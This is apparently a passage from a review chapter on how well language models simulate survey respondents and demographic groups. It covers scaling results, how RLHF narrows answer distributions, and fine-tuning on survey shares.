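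One study tested four open-weight models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, on six questions from the World Values Survey in six countries and on a 50-item personality test in three. It simulated 300 respondents for each country and prompting method. The results depended mainly on the prompt. Telling the model only that it was an average person born and living in the country produced 184–501% of the human divergence. Detailed personas with a job, a religion, personality traits and hobbies produced 14–59%. A third method, which expanded one-line descriptions into characters, fell in between, at 44–99%.

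The detailed personas had the lowest average Jensen–Shannon distance from the human answers in six of the eight combinations of model and survey, but they flattened differences between countries the most in all eight. A researcher who chose the method with the lowest distance would therefore usually have picked the one that flattened the most. The persona generator may explain much of the flattening. It drew traits from the same list in the same way for every country, so the simulated Kenyans and Germans had similar religions and incomes. The caricature may likewise come from the prompt, because asking for the "average" person 300 times encourages nearly the same answer each time.

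Chae and colleagues also took the real answers to the World Values Survey questions and replaced each country's distribution with the average of the six countries. This erased all differences between countries, but the resulting error was only 9% of the simulations' median error. For the personality test, it was 2%. The simulations' errors were therefore many times larger than the differences they were supposed to capture, which helps explain why the survey average is so hard to beat. All the prompts were in English and the models were fairly small, so larger models prompted in local languages might do better.

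### Answers that follow the label

Some simulations start from a real person instead of an invented one. In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) gave models eight of a respondent's earlier answers, with or without 15 demographic traits, and had them predict the person's answers to other questions. They used American respondents from Pew's 2019 survey on economic inequality, which is part of OpinionQA, and from a 2023 international survey on national identity. They tested eleven open-weight models on both surveys and three commercial models on the Pew data only. For comparison, they fitted a logistic regression, an ordinary statistical model, to other respondents' answers, using the same information.

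The surveys clearly supported 1,281 differences between groups in the Pew data and 1,268 in the other survey, counting only differences of at least five percentage points with a confidence interval that excluded zero. With the demographic record in the prompt, the median open-weight model reproduced 42% of the Pew differences, up from 23% without it. The differences it produced were typically about a fifth of their real size. The statistical model recovered 74% of the size of the differences in the Pew data and 55% in the other survey. It had the advantage of using other people's answers to the same question, so it can't be used for new questions, but its results show that the information in the prompt was enough to do much better.

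The group differences in models' predictions come mostly from the demographic record in the prompt. Wang and colleagues tested this by keeping each person's own earlier answers but attaching someone else's demographic record. If the models had relied on the earlier answers, their predictions should still have differed between the real groups, but mostly they didn't. The median model reproduced 36% of the group differences in the Pew survey when the researchers grouped its predictions by the record in the prompt, and 12% when they grouped them by people's true traits. In the survey, people with incomes of $100,000 or more were 45 percentage points more likely than those with $30,000–50,000 to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. The predictions differed by 51 points between people labelled with these incomes, but by 2 points between people who actually had them.

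Researchers often validate simulated respondents by checking whether they reproduce known differences between groups. A model can pass much of that check by responding to the group label alone, so passing it is weak evidence that the model represents the people in those groups.

Labels worked much better for people's circumstances than for their opinions. The median model reproduced 76% of the Pew differences in matters such as savings and debts, compared with 92% for the statistical model. For attitudes, the median model reproduced only 22% of the differences, compared with 77%. Some of the errors would change a study's conclusion. Black respondents were 20 points less likely than white respondents to say that reducing inequality should not be a federal priority, but seven of the eleven models put the two groups within five points of each other. Catholics were 34 points more likely than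 atheists to say that the government isn't responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but in seven models' answers atheists were more likely to say this.

The models were worst at reproducing differences by religion and ethnic origin. For differences in attitudes between religious groups in the Pew data, the median size that the models preserved was zero. In the other survey, nearly half of the differences by ethnic origin that the models produced were the reverse of the real ones. Even the best models, including commercial ones, reproduced only about 60% of the Pew differences.

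The finding about circumstances seems to conflict with Ratto's, where models erased differences in access to services. This may be because the questions differed. Stock ownership is closely tied to income, so an income label is nearly enough to predict it. Access to services depends on many things that a label leaves out, such as where someone lives.

### Why some studies find flattening and others caricature

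Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, reached almost the opposite conclusion to Wang and colleagues. They tested two Claude and two Llama models on ten questions from the General Social Survey, an American survey of social attitudes, and 16 from the World Values Survey in 63 countries. Their measure is the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains:

η² = variation between groups / total variation

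Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. For attitudes to gender roles, they explained about 10% of the variation in real answers and 60–69% in simulated ones. The simulated share was too high for nearly every model and prompt in both surveys.

η², the share of variation in answers that group membership explains, can rise because the groups move apart or because the members of each group become more alike. Suppose half of one group answers 1 on a five-point scale and half answers 3, while half of another group answers 3 and half answers 5. Group membership explains 50% of the variation. If a model has everyone in the first group answer 3 and everyone in the second answer 4, the gap between the groups' averages falls from two points to one, but membership now explains 100%. So η² can be high even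 when a model understates the differences between groups, if it reduces the variation within them enough.

Chen and colleagues found that models also exaggerated the differences between groups. They measured the gap between the groups with the largest and smallest shares of answers at the high end of the scale, and the gap in the models' answers was two to four times the real one. In at least half of the cases, the most extreme group in the models' answers was the wrong one. In up to 41% of the international cases, the models produced a large gap between groups that hardly differ in reality.

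Some of the contradiction comes from how researchers collect the answers, because the same model can appear to flatten or caricature groups depending on the method. Suppose support for a policy is 60% in one group and 40% in another, and a model gives each member of the first group a 52% chance of saying yes and each member of the second a 48% chance. Averaging these probabilities, as Wang and colleagues do, gives a gap of four points instead of 20, which is flattening. Taking the more likely answer for each person gives 100% and 0%, which is extreme caricature.

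In a Pew experiment described in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) built a simulated double of each survey participant from the person's profile and earlier answers, and took one answer from each double. The simulated surveys estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. The doubles also exaggerated differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal (see the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*).

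How the answers were collected can't be the whole explanation. When Chen and colleagues asked for a probability for each answer instead of a single choice, the overall distributions improved greatly, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence on the American questions falling from 0.056–0.090 to 0.011–0.023. But group membership still explained too much of the variation. The subject of the question probably matters too. Chen and colleagues' most dramatic cases involve political labels, which writers routinely tie to particular opinions. Wang and colleagues' worst cases involve religion and ethnic origin on questions about economics and citizenship, where the usual associations may be weak or misleading. No study has yet varied the topic, the label and the method of collection together, so this remains a guess.

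Models' answers may also vary with traits that don't affect people's answers. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) changed one demographic field at a time in the prompt. The models' answers changed with every field, even where the human data showed no effect. Adding detail to a persona therefore creates more chances for error, and the resulting variation can look like evidence of diversity.

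### Groups as outsiders see them

A model might reproduce the differences between groups and still not answer as their members would. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) compared four models with 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities, using nine mostly open-ended questions. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. For several groups, the models' answers were closer to these outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers.

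When a prompt names a group, a model may repeat what others say about the group rather than answer as its members would. One proposed explanation is that people seldom state their identity when they write, so in the training text a group's name often appears in text about its members and less often in text by them. If this is right, more text of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem, but text that records who wrote it might.

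Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson also found that the models' answers for a group varied less than its members' answers did. They call this loss of variation within a group flattening, while Chae and colleagues use the word for a loss of differences between countries. The two can occur separately. For example, a simulation could preserve the real difference between women and men while making all the women agree.

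Replacing a label such as "a Black woman" with a name common in that group brought the models' answers closer to those of its members, and a higher temperature made the answers more varied, but neither change removed the problem. Names also can't replace every label, because many identities, such as being disabled or belonging to a particular generation, have no typical name.

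## What larger models and standard post-training do to the gap

Many of the models in these comparisons were small, and most are now old. If their errors come from too few parameters or too little training, those errors should shrink as developers build larger models, but errors that come from post-training could persist at any size.

### More computation, less error

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, measured the effect of extra computation on its own. They used 85 base models with the same architecture, all trained on text from the same large collection of English web pages. The models had 0.2 to 12 billion parameters, and training each one took 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. The same number of operations can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot, so the researchers compared the best combination of model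 size and amount of text at each level of computation.

The models performed three kinds of task. For opinions, each prompt described a group by country, sex, age, education, social class, religiosity and type of settlement, and the model predicted how the group's members answered questions in the World Values Survey. For behaviour, the models predicted people's choices in Psych-101, a collection of psychology experiments. For forecasting, they used the earlier answers of participants in a long-running American study to predict the answers the same people gave in 2019.

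Error fell steadily as computation increased in all three areas. The fitted trend explains 85% of the variation in error for opinions, 88% for forecasting and 97% for behaviour. Nobody had trained these models to answer surveys, so they must have picked up the ability from ordinary web text.

The measure of error for opinions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between people's shares P and the model's shares Q:

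KL(P, Q) = Σ P(y) ln[P(y)/Q(y)]

The error is 0 for a perfect match and grows without limit as the model's probability for an answer that people do give approaches zero. If a population splits evenly on a yes-or-no question, a model that predicts an 80–20 split has an error of about 0.22, and one that predicts an 89–11 split has an error of about 0.47.

More computation helps much less on some tasks than on others. For one experiment in which people repeatedly choose between options with unknown rewards, Ziems and colleagues estimate that 40 times more computation would raise accuracy from 72% to 90%. They expect no improvement from scale alone on at least a third of the psychology experiments. In forecasting, the best model was right 65% of the time. Another five percentage points would take over 1,000 times more computation, and the trend levels off at 77%.

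Poor scaling doesn't always mean that a model can't represent the behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on the experiments and re-examined five tasks that had scaled badly. On one, about how people's impatience relates to their choices, larger models now did better. The proposed explanation is that the participants differed from the people whose behaviour the web text describes. On the other four tasks, size still made no reliable difference.

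### Canada and Myanmar

The 85 models are too weak to show how useful a simulation could become, so Ziems and colleagues also tested 35 existing base models with up to 70 billion parameters. Developers had trained these models in different ways, so the researchers could not isolate the effect of computation. They combined each model's results on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming into a single general ability score, and checked how well it predicted the model's errors on opinions.

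More capable models are usually better at predicting Canadian opinion, but hardly more likely to be better at predicting Pakistani opinion. General ability explains 60% of the differences in accuracy between models for Canada, but only 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan. This is probably because some countries appear much less often in the training text. In a sample of one billion tokens from the web pages used to train the 85 models, the names of ten Canadian cities appear 27,107 times, compared with 3,627 times for ten Pakistani cities and 761 times for ten cities in Myanmar. The link between general ability and accuracy tends to be closer for countries whose cities appear more often, with a correlation of 0.7. However, city names are a crude measure of how much a model can learn about a country, and the counts cover only eight countries.

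Ziems and colleagues are nevertheless optimistic about Myanmar. The lowest average error among the 35 models was 0.48 there, higher than in any other country. Among the 85 smaller models, the error for Myanmar tended to fall by 0.25 with each tenfold increase in computation. They divide 0.48 by 0.25 and conclude that the error would approach zero with as little as 10^1.92, or about 83, times the computation.

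That would be correct if every tenfold increase in computation subtracted 0.25 from the error. But the paper states its scaling law as a power law, in which the slope applies to the logarithm of the error:

log(error) = a − 0.25 × log(computation)

The forecast depends on whether the slope of −0.25 belongs to the error or to its logarithm. If it belongs to the logarithm, a tenfold increase in computation multiplies the error by 10^(−0.25), or 0.56. With 83 times the computation, the error falls from 0.48 to 0.48 × 83^(−0.25) = 0.16, which is the error of a model that puts an even split at 76 to 24. Halving the error takes 16 times the computation, and no amount brings it to zero. If the slope belongs to the error itself, the forecast is a straight line. Even then, the line can't hold for long, because beyond 83 times the computation it predicts a negative error, and KL divergence is never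 negative.

Survey noise also keeps the error above zero. Some groups may have had as few as 30 respondents to a question. With four possible answers, a model that predicted exactly what share of the whole group would give each answer would still have an average error of about (4 − 1)/(2 × 30) = 0.05 against a sample of that size. If the power law holds, reducing the error from 0.48 to 0.05 would take about 8,500 times as much computation.

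A bigger worry is that the study's two sets of results are hard to reconcile. Computation explains 90% of the variation in error for Myanmar among the 85 small models, but general ability explains almost none of it among the 35 larger ones, even though more capable models have usually been trained with more computation. The gains may flatten out at larger sizes, or differences in the developers' training text may outweigh them. The larger models are also far outside the range of the fit. Yi 1.5 34B, the best model at forecasting, was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 7,000 times as many operations as the largest of the controlled runs. Ziems and colleagues cite a case in which such a forecast held at 300 times the fitted range, and they ask readers to treat their own forecasts as rough magnitudes.

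The figure of 83 therefore deserves little weight. The contrast between countries is better supported and suggests that general progress in language models will improve simulations of Canadians sooner than those of Pakistanis.

### Twenty datasets and 45 models

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, built a broader test that includes assistants as well as base models. It combines 20 datasets, among them opinion surveys from four continents, moral dilemmas, gambles, personality questionnaires and ratings of jokes, with participants from more than 130 countries. For each question, a model predicts the share of people who gave each answer, either among all participants or in a group with one stated trait. The score is

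S = 100 × [1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U)]

where U gives every answer equal weight. A perfect match scores 100, and a model no better than equal weights scores 0. If people split 80 to 20, equal weights are off by 0.3. A model that puts the split at 70 to 30 is off by 0.1, so it scores 67. The formula breaks down when people split evenly, so in practice the benchmark divides by the average of TV(P, U) over all the questions in a dataset.

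The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80. Its average total variation distance from people's answers was 0.191, compared with 0.348 when every answer is given equal weight. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below 0. All 45 date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the much stronger models of late 2026 could score higher than 40.80. The newer models in BehaviorBench still showed a gap larger than noise alone would explain, though on different tasks and by a different measure.

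Size helps, though unevenly. These are the SimBench scores of three families of open models:

| | 7–8 billion parameters | 12–14 billion | 27–32 billion | 70–72 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, base | 8.8 | 11.9 | 12.3 | 13.3 | |
| Qwen2.5, assistant | 6.4 | 20.8 | 23.8 | 27.6 | |
| Gemma 3, base | | 7.7 | 5.5 | | |
| Gemma 3, assistant | | 18.6 | 18.3 | | |
| Llama 3.1, base | 4.1 | | | 1.2 | |
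| Llama 3.1, assistant | −0.2 | | | 16.6 | 28.4 |

The Llama assistants gain about 17 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. At that rate, a score of 70 would require a model with more than 100 trillion parameters. The base models gain much less, and for Llama and Gemma the larger base model is slightly worse.

Longer reasoning made almost no difference to SimBench scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.80 to 39.46 when it could reason for up to 4,000 tokens first, and o4-mini's rose from 27.77 to 28.99 at a higher reasoning setting. Hu and colleagues suspect that deliberation makes the predicted people too rational, but they didn't test this. Knowledge seems to matter more. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, and at 0.48 with scores on competition mathematics.

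Even the best models often did worse than equal weights on questionnaires about manipulative personality traits and belief in conspiracy theories. Post-training may discourage a model from portraying people with these traits or beliefs, which would distort its picture of a population even if it had learned how common such people are.

### Consensus and division

Post-training raised scores on questions where most people agree and lowered them on the most divisive questions. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions and sorted the questions by normalised entropy, a measure of disagreement that is 0 when everybody gives the same answer and 1 when the answers are evenly spread. On questions with a near-consensus, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank in almost a straight line as disagreement grew, reached zero at an entropy of about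 0.8 and became a loss above that. For a yes-or-no question, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of 76 to 24. Gallup's question on abortion, leaving out people with no opinion, has an entropy of 0.93.

Post-training added an average of 4.72 points across all questions. In a statistical breakdown, narrower predictions subtracted 1.74 points, and everything else, probably including a better grasp of the instructions, added 6.46.

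The base models may do well on divisive questions partly because their predictions are fairly flat. Suppose the average distance in the denominator is 0.33. A model that gives every answer equal weight is off by 0.05 when people split 55 to 45, so it scores 85. When they split 90 to 10, it is off by 0.4 and scores −21. Any model with fairly flat predictions will look good on divisive questions and bad on the rest, even if it knows nothing about the people concerned. Most of the base models beat equal weights by only a modest margin, so some of their apparent sensitivity to disagreement may reflect ignorance of what people think.

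The comparison also changes both the model and the method of measurement. Hu and colleagues read the base models' predictions from first-token probabilities but asked the assistants to state percentages. When they used first-token probabilities for the assistants too, the scores fell for every assistant they tested, often to far below 0. Post-training probably harms a model's own answers more than these results suggest, because the assistants were describing a population, and their descriptions can remain accurate while their own answers become uniform.

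### Why reinforcement learning sharpens the shares

RLHF gives a mathematical reason to expect this narrowing. Developers adjust the model's probabilities π to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model, usually the model as it was before this step. The second term is a penalty for moving away from it, and β sets the size of the penalty. (This β has nothing to do with the one that measured how consistently people choose.)

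Suppose the model can give any probability to any response. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another must leave the total unchanged. This requires r(y) − β ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)] to be the same for every response y, and rearranging gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

Now take two responses, a and b, where a share p of people choose a. In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between their rewards is ln[p/(1 − p)], so

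π(a)/π(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] × [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β)

If the reference model gives both responses equally often and 60% of people choose *a*, the trained model's odds of giving *a* are 1.5 to the power 1/β. With β = 1, the model gives *a* 60% of the time, the same share as among people. With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives *a* 98% of the time.

| People who choose a | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
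|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | over 99.99% |

With an even reference model, lowering β has the same effect as lowering the temperature. Multiplying all the rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so a value of β means little unless the scale of the rewards is also given. With no penalty, a 51% majority is enough to make the model give answer a every time.

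Gallup's abortion question shows how this could affect a minority. Suppose a reward model exactly reproduced the share of Americans who gave each of the three answers, and the reference model gave each answer equally often. With β = 0.1, the assistant would answer "certain circumstances" 97.7% of the time and "any circumstances" 2.3% of the time. It would answer "not at all", as 17% of Americans do, about three times in 100,000.

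The formula describes the best solution for a model of unlimited capacity, so a larger model would only come closer to the sharpened shares. In Hu and colleagues' slightly different account, pre-training penalizes a model for missing any answer that occurs in the text, while RLHF rewards it for concentrating on a single peak of its target. That difference matters when a model can't fit its target, but a model that can will match all the peaks under either kind of training, and the narrowing then comes from the target itself.

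### Preference collapse

The reference model can distort the shares even when β is 1. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem in detail in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. Suppose again that 60% of people choose a, but the reference model gives it only 20% of the time. The odds of a after training are 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, so the new model gives a in 27% of its replies. If the reference model gives a 1% of the time, the new model gives it 1.5% of the time. If the reference model never gives a, no reward can make the new model give it.

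Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a model practically ignores a minority's preferences. In the example, the model would ignore the majority's preferences instead. This bias remains even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, so it is distinct from the problems of pooling people's choices into a single score.

To see whether the extreme case occurs in practice, they drew pairs of responses to the same prompt from two small models, Llama 2 7B and OPT-1.3B. In most pairs, the reference model gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Length is a likely cause, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. The result is weaker evidence about opinions than it looks, because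 a model can express the same view in countless ways, each very improbable, and representation depends on their total probability.

The proposed remedy replaces the penalty with a term that rewards varied output, so training maximises the average of r(y) − ln π(y). The best solution is then proportional to e^(r(y)), and a preference of 60 to 40 produces replies in the ratio 60 to 40 regardless of the reference model. On its own, this change made OPT-1.3B write gibberish, probably because there are so many meaningless strings and each can receive a little probability. A second version applies the new term only to responses to which the reference model gives a reasonably high probability. It reduced the average KL divergence from the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT, so more than half of the mismatch remained in both cases.

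Matching a reward model also differs from matching a population's opinions. Supporters and opponents of legal abortion might all prefer a reply that sets out both sides. A model that reproduced their preferences would write balanced summaries, and readers couldn't tell from them how many people are on each side.

### Sameness within and between models

If training sharpens a model's distribution, the model should repeat itself when people ask for something open-ended. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 such requests from real chatbot conversations and drew 50 responses to each request from each model. They tested more than 70 models and report 25 in detail. They used an embedding model to turn each response into a vector, or list of numbers, and measured the similarity of two responses by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when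 the vectors point in the same direction.

When one model answered the same request several times, the average similarity between its responses was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models' responses was nearly as high, ranging from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models in Alibaba's Qwen family produced the same nine words. If different models give such similar responses, asking several of them won't necessarily produce a wider range of views than asking one.

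Whether these numbers are high depends on the comparison. Responses to unrelated requests have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, but responses to the same request would be more similar than that whoever wrote them, because they share a subject and a format. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues reanalysed responses from 43 of the original models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). They picked out pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them were above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request does not explain all of the similarity. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the figure for unrelated requests as a guide to the scale, not as a matched baseline.

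The best-known example in the original study is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the responses in two dimensions and saw two groups, one about a river and a smaller one about a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the metaphors in the 43 models' responses. The river appeared in 90% of responses and weaving in 3%, and there were many rarer ideas. Time was also one of the least varied of 12 topics they tried with newer models.

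One idea in 90% of responses is a high share, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how often they still do. Schaeffer and colleagues began collecting human responses but abandoned the comparison because they suspected that AI had written most of them. Without a human baseline, the sameness could be a defect of the models or an accurate reflection of how people write.

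Changing the prompt can close some of the gap. Asking the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés cut the most common idea's share of classifiable responses from 48% to about 35%, averaged over the 12 topics. The number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. The models could already produce the rarer ideas, and the new prompt made them more frequent.

These results can't show that post-training causes the sameness, because neither study compared base models with assistants built from them. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data sources and training on text written by other models as other possible causes.

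The researchers also compared the scores of six reward models with average human ratings of 750 responses, each rated by 25 people. The agreement was weaker for responses that divided the raters, and for sets of responses that people rated about equally. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because when average ratings are nearly equal, the differences between them are largely noise, which no judge could predict well. But a reward model that assigns clearly different scores to equally good responses would still do damage, since RLHF turns those differences into a strong preference for one of them.

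### What size can't change

An assistant that has learned Gallup's abortion figures exactly and has been through the training in the earlier example, with β = 0.1, would give a researcher the correct percentages, but if a thousand people asked it to pick an answer, the distribution of its replies would differ from the public's by 0.49 in total variation distance. A larger model with the same rewards and the same β would have the same error. A base model trained on almost no text from Myanmar will misestimate opinion there, however faithfully it reproduces the shares it has learned. More computation reduces this second kind of error, provided that the training text contains the information.

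The two errors can be of similar size. In experiments by Meister and colleagues, GPT-4's first-token probabilities were more than twice as far from people's answers as the percentages it stated. The error in the stated percentages comes mostly from lack of knowledge and survey noise. The study had no base version of GPT-4 for comparison, so post-training may not account for all of the difference between the two methods, but lack of knowledge can't explain it.

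Developers can therefore reduce the second error without a larger model. They can choose a larger β, reward variety, or train on whole distributions of answers, as Spectrum Tuning does. For survey questions, software can pick answers at random in proportion to the percentages a model states. These methods don't help with Pakistan or Myanmar, where the stated percentages are likely to be wrong and the models lack evidence of what people there think.

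## Models trained on survey data

Web text seldom records who wrote it or how many people would agree with it. Surveys record both, so several teams have trained models on survey results. This training brings the probability a model gives each answer closer to the share of people who chose it. The improvement depends on whether the question, group, country or year is new to the model.

### Training on shares

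In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, each prompt comes with one correct continuation. For a survey question, researchers replace that continuation with the share of people who gave each answer. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, gives an example from Pew's American surveys, which asked what priority the federal government should give to spending more on education. 53.8% of respondents said it should be a top priority, 34.0% said an important but not a top priority, 8.2% said a lower priority, and 3.9% said it should not be done.

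The prompt usually names a group or country. The software rescales the model's first-token probabilities for the lettered answers to add up to one, then computes the cross-entropy between people's shares P and the model's shares Q:

CE(P, Q) = −Σ P(y) ln Q(y)

For the education question, three possible models would have these losses:

| Model's shares | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 2.14 |
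| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1.39 |
| The same as people's | 1.03 |

Cross-entropy is the entropy of people's answers plus the KL divergence between P and Q. The entropy, 1.03 here, doesn't depend on the model, so the loss is lowest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens when the model's shares equal people's.

Training moves the model toward that point in small steps. The model computes a score for each letter, then converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is Q(y) − P(y), the model's share minus the survey's. If the model starts from equal shares, the slope is 0.25 − 0.538 = −0.288 for "top priority" and 0.25 − 0.039 = 0.211 for "should not be done", so the update raises the first score and lowers the second. The slopes are all zero only when every share matches. Because the scores for all questions depend on the same parameters, each update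 also changes the model's answers to other questions. This can improve its answers to questions it has never seen, but it can also damage unrelated abilities.

If the target were only the most common answer, the loss would be −ln Q("top priority"), which is lowest when the model always gives that answer. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) compared this target with the share of people who gave each answer, using Llama 2 7B. On new questions, the model's average Wasserstein distance from people's answers was 0.173 before fine-tuning. Training on the most common answer reduced it only to 0.163, while training on the shares reduced it to 0.106. Repeating each question 100 times, with single answers in proportion to the shares, worked almost as well (0.107) but needed far more computation.

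Unlike RLHF, this loss has no reward that can turn a 60% majority into near-unanimity. But it treats each question separately, so it doesn't directly train a model on which answers tend to occur together. Williams and colleagues also found this weakness in a model fine-tuned on forum posts.

### New questions

For their main experiment, Suh and colleagues assembled SubPOP, a dataset of 3,362 questions and about 70,000 response distributions. The training part has 3,229 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, with the answers of 22 groups defined by traits such as region, income, party and religion. They tested the trained models on OpinionQA, which comes from other rounds of the same panel, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. The table gives average Wasserstein distances for the same style of prompt before and after training:

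| | OpinionQA, before | OpinionQA, after | General Social Survey, before | General Social Survey, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.196 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| Equal shares | 0.178 | | 0.208 | |
| Survey noise | 0.031 | | 0.033 | |

Before training on survey data, the smallest model barely beat a baseline that gives every answer option an equal share. After training, it beat the 70-billion-parameter model without this training on both tests, so most of its original error was not due to a lack of capacity. Even the best trained model is about three times as far from people's answers as survey noise would explain.

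More training data would help, but with diminishing returns. Training on a random quarter of the data produced 72–78% of the improvement gained from using all of it. Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data would reduce Mistral 7B's error from 0.096 to 0.07. If all the extra data came from new questions, about 80,000 would be needed.

Training on shares can also undo much of the narrowing that post-training causes. The assistant version of Llama 2 7B scored 0.308 on OpinionQA before this training, far worse than predicting equal shares for every answer, and 0.109 after it, nearly level with the base model. Its improvement carried over less well to a different survey, the General Social Survey, where it scored 0.148 compared with 0.121 for the base model.

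Some of the gain comes from making overconfident predictions flatter. Jo trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small assistant, on 70% of OpinionQA's questions without naming any groups. On questions the model hadn't seen, training reduced the average Wasserstein distance from 0.22 to 0.13. Using a single temperature for all questions, without training, reduced it to 0.17, about half of the improvement from training. Choosing the best temperature for each question, which requires knowing the correct shares in advance, reduced it only to 0.11, because temperature can't correct the order in which the model ranks the answers.

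In another experiment, Jo trained a model on one topic at a time and tested it on the others. The model improved for almost every pair of topics. Some of the largest gains came from training on politics or COVID-19 and testing on trust in institutions. The differences between pairs suggest that related topics share some information, but flatter predictions could explain part of the improvement here too.

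Predicting how people respond to an experiment is harder than predicting their answers to other new questions. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) introduces Chiron, a model trained on 63 social science experiments, psychological questionnaires and personal writing, and tested on 15 other experiments. Researchers rarely publish participants' individual answers, so the team generated virtual respondents whose answers matched the published averages, standard deviations and effects.

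Chiron got the direction of an effect right 90.5% of the time. Effect size here is Cohen's d, the difference between two conditions' averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. Across 25 effects, Chiron's average error in effect size was 0.224, compared with 1.254 to 3.895 for leading general-purpose models.

Simulated answers that vary too little can produce errors as large as those of the general-purpose models. Suppose a change in a scenario raises people's average rating from 3.0 to 3.5, with a standard deviation of 1. The effect size (Cohen's d) is then 0.5. A simulation that gets both averages right but has a standard deviation of 0.2 produces a d of 2.5. Much of Chiron's advantage may therefore come from restoring the spread of answers rather than from better predictions of how people react.

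### New groups

Llama 2 7B trained on SubPOP improved on all four age groups in OpinionQA, even though the SubPOP training data contain no age groups. On average, training closed 44.7% of the gap between the untrained model and survey noise for the age groups, and 46.7% for the 22 groups in the training data. The smallest improvement Suh and colleagues report for a group outside the training data was 27.5%, for people whose race was recorded as "other".

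A model could predict a group's answers more accurately just by getting better at predicting Americans in general, while ignoring the group's name. To check for this, the researchers named one education level in the prompt and compared the model's prediction with the answers of people at another level. The difference tended to be larger when the two levels were further apart, as it is between real groups, even though the training data contained only two education groups. The untrained model showed no such pattern. So at least part of what the model learned was specific to the group in the prompt.

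All 22 groups in the training data gained by similar amounts, with 38–54% of the gap closed. Suh and colleagues suggest this is because each group had the same number of training examples. Other experiments show that equal amounts of data don't always produce similar gains. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) describes models trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with the same budget for each group. The models became better at predicting every group's most common answers, but the gaps between groups widened. Democrats started ahead of Republicans and gained more, which roughly doubled the gap. Women started behind men, gained about three times as much and overtook them. This measure doesn't cover the rest of each group's distribution of answers, so the results don't directly contradict those for SubPOP.

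*Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) reports that training on data from about 30 participants in a behavioural experiment was enough to make simulated answers much more varied. But drawing equal proportions from each ethnic group didn't reliably bring the simulated answers closer to those of minority participants, and the match remained best for white participants. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), training on experimental data improved the match by an average of 28.5% across demographic categories. The worst-matched groups also benefited, but the gap between them and the best-matched groups shrank by only 10.6%.

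*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) corrected models' output without changing their parameters. The researchers paired the share of responses that a model predicted for each answer with the real share, then fitted a regression to the pairs. If a model tends to predict 60% when the real share is 25%, the regression lowers such predictions. The software then rescales the corrected shares to add up to 100%. One to ten complete response distributions were often enough to fit the regression. Across three surveys and 15 models, the correction helped in 94.8% of set-ups, with an average gain of 16.3%.

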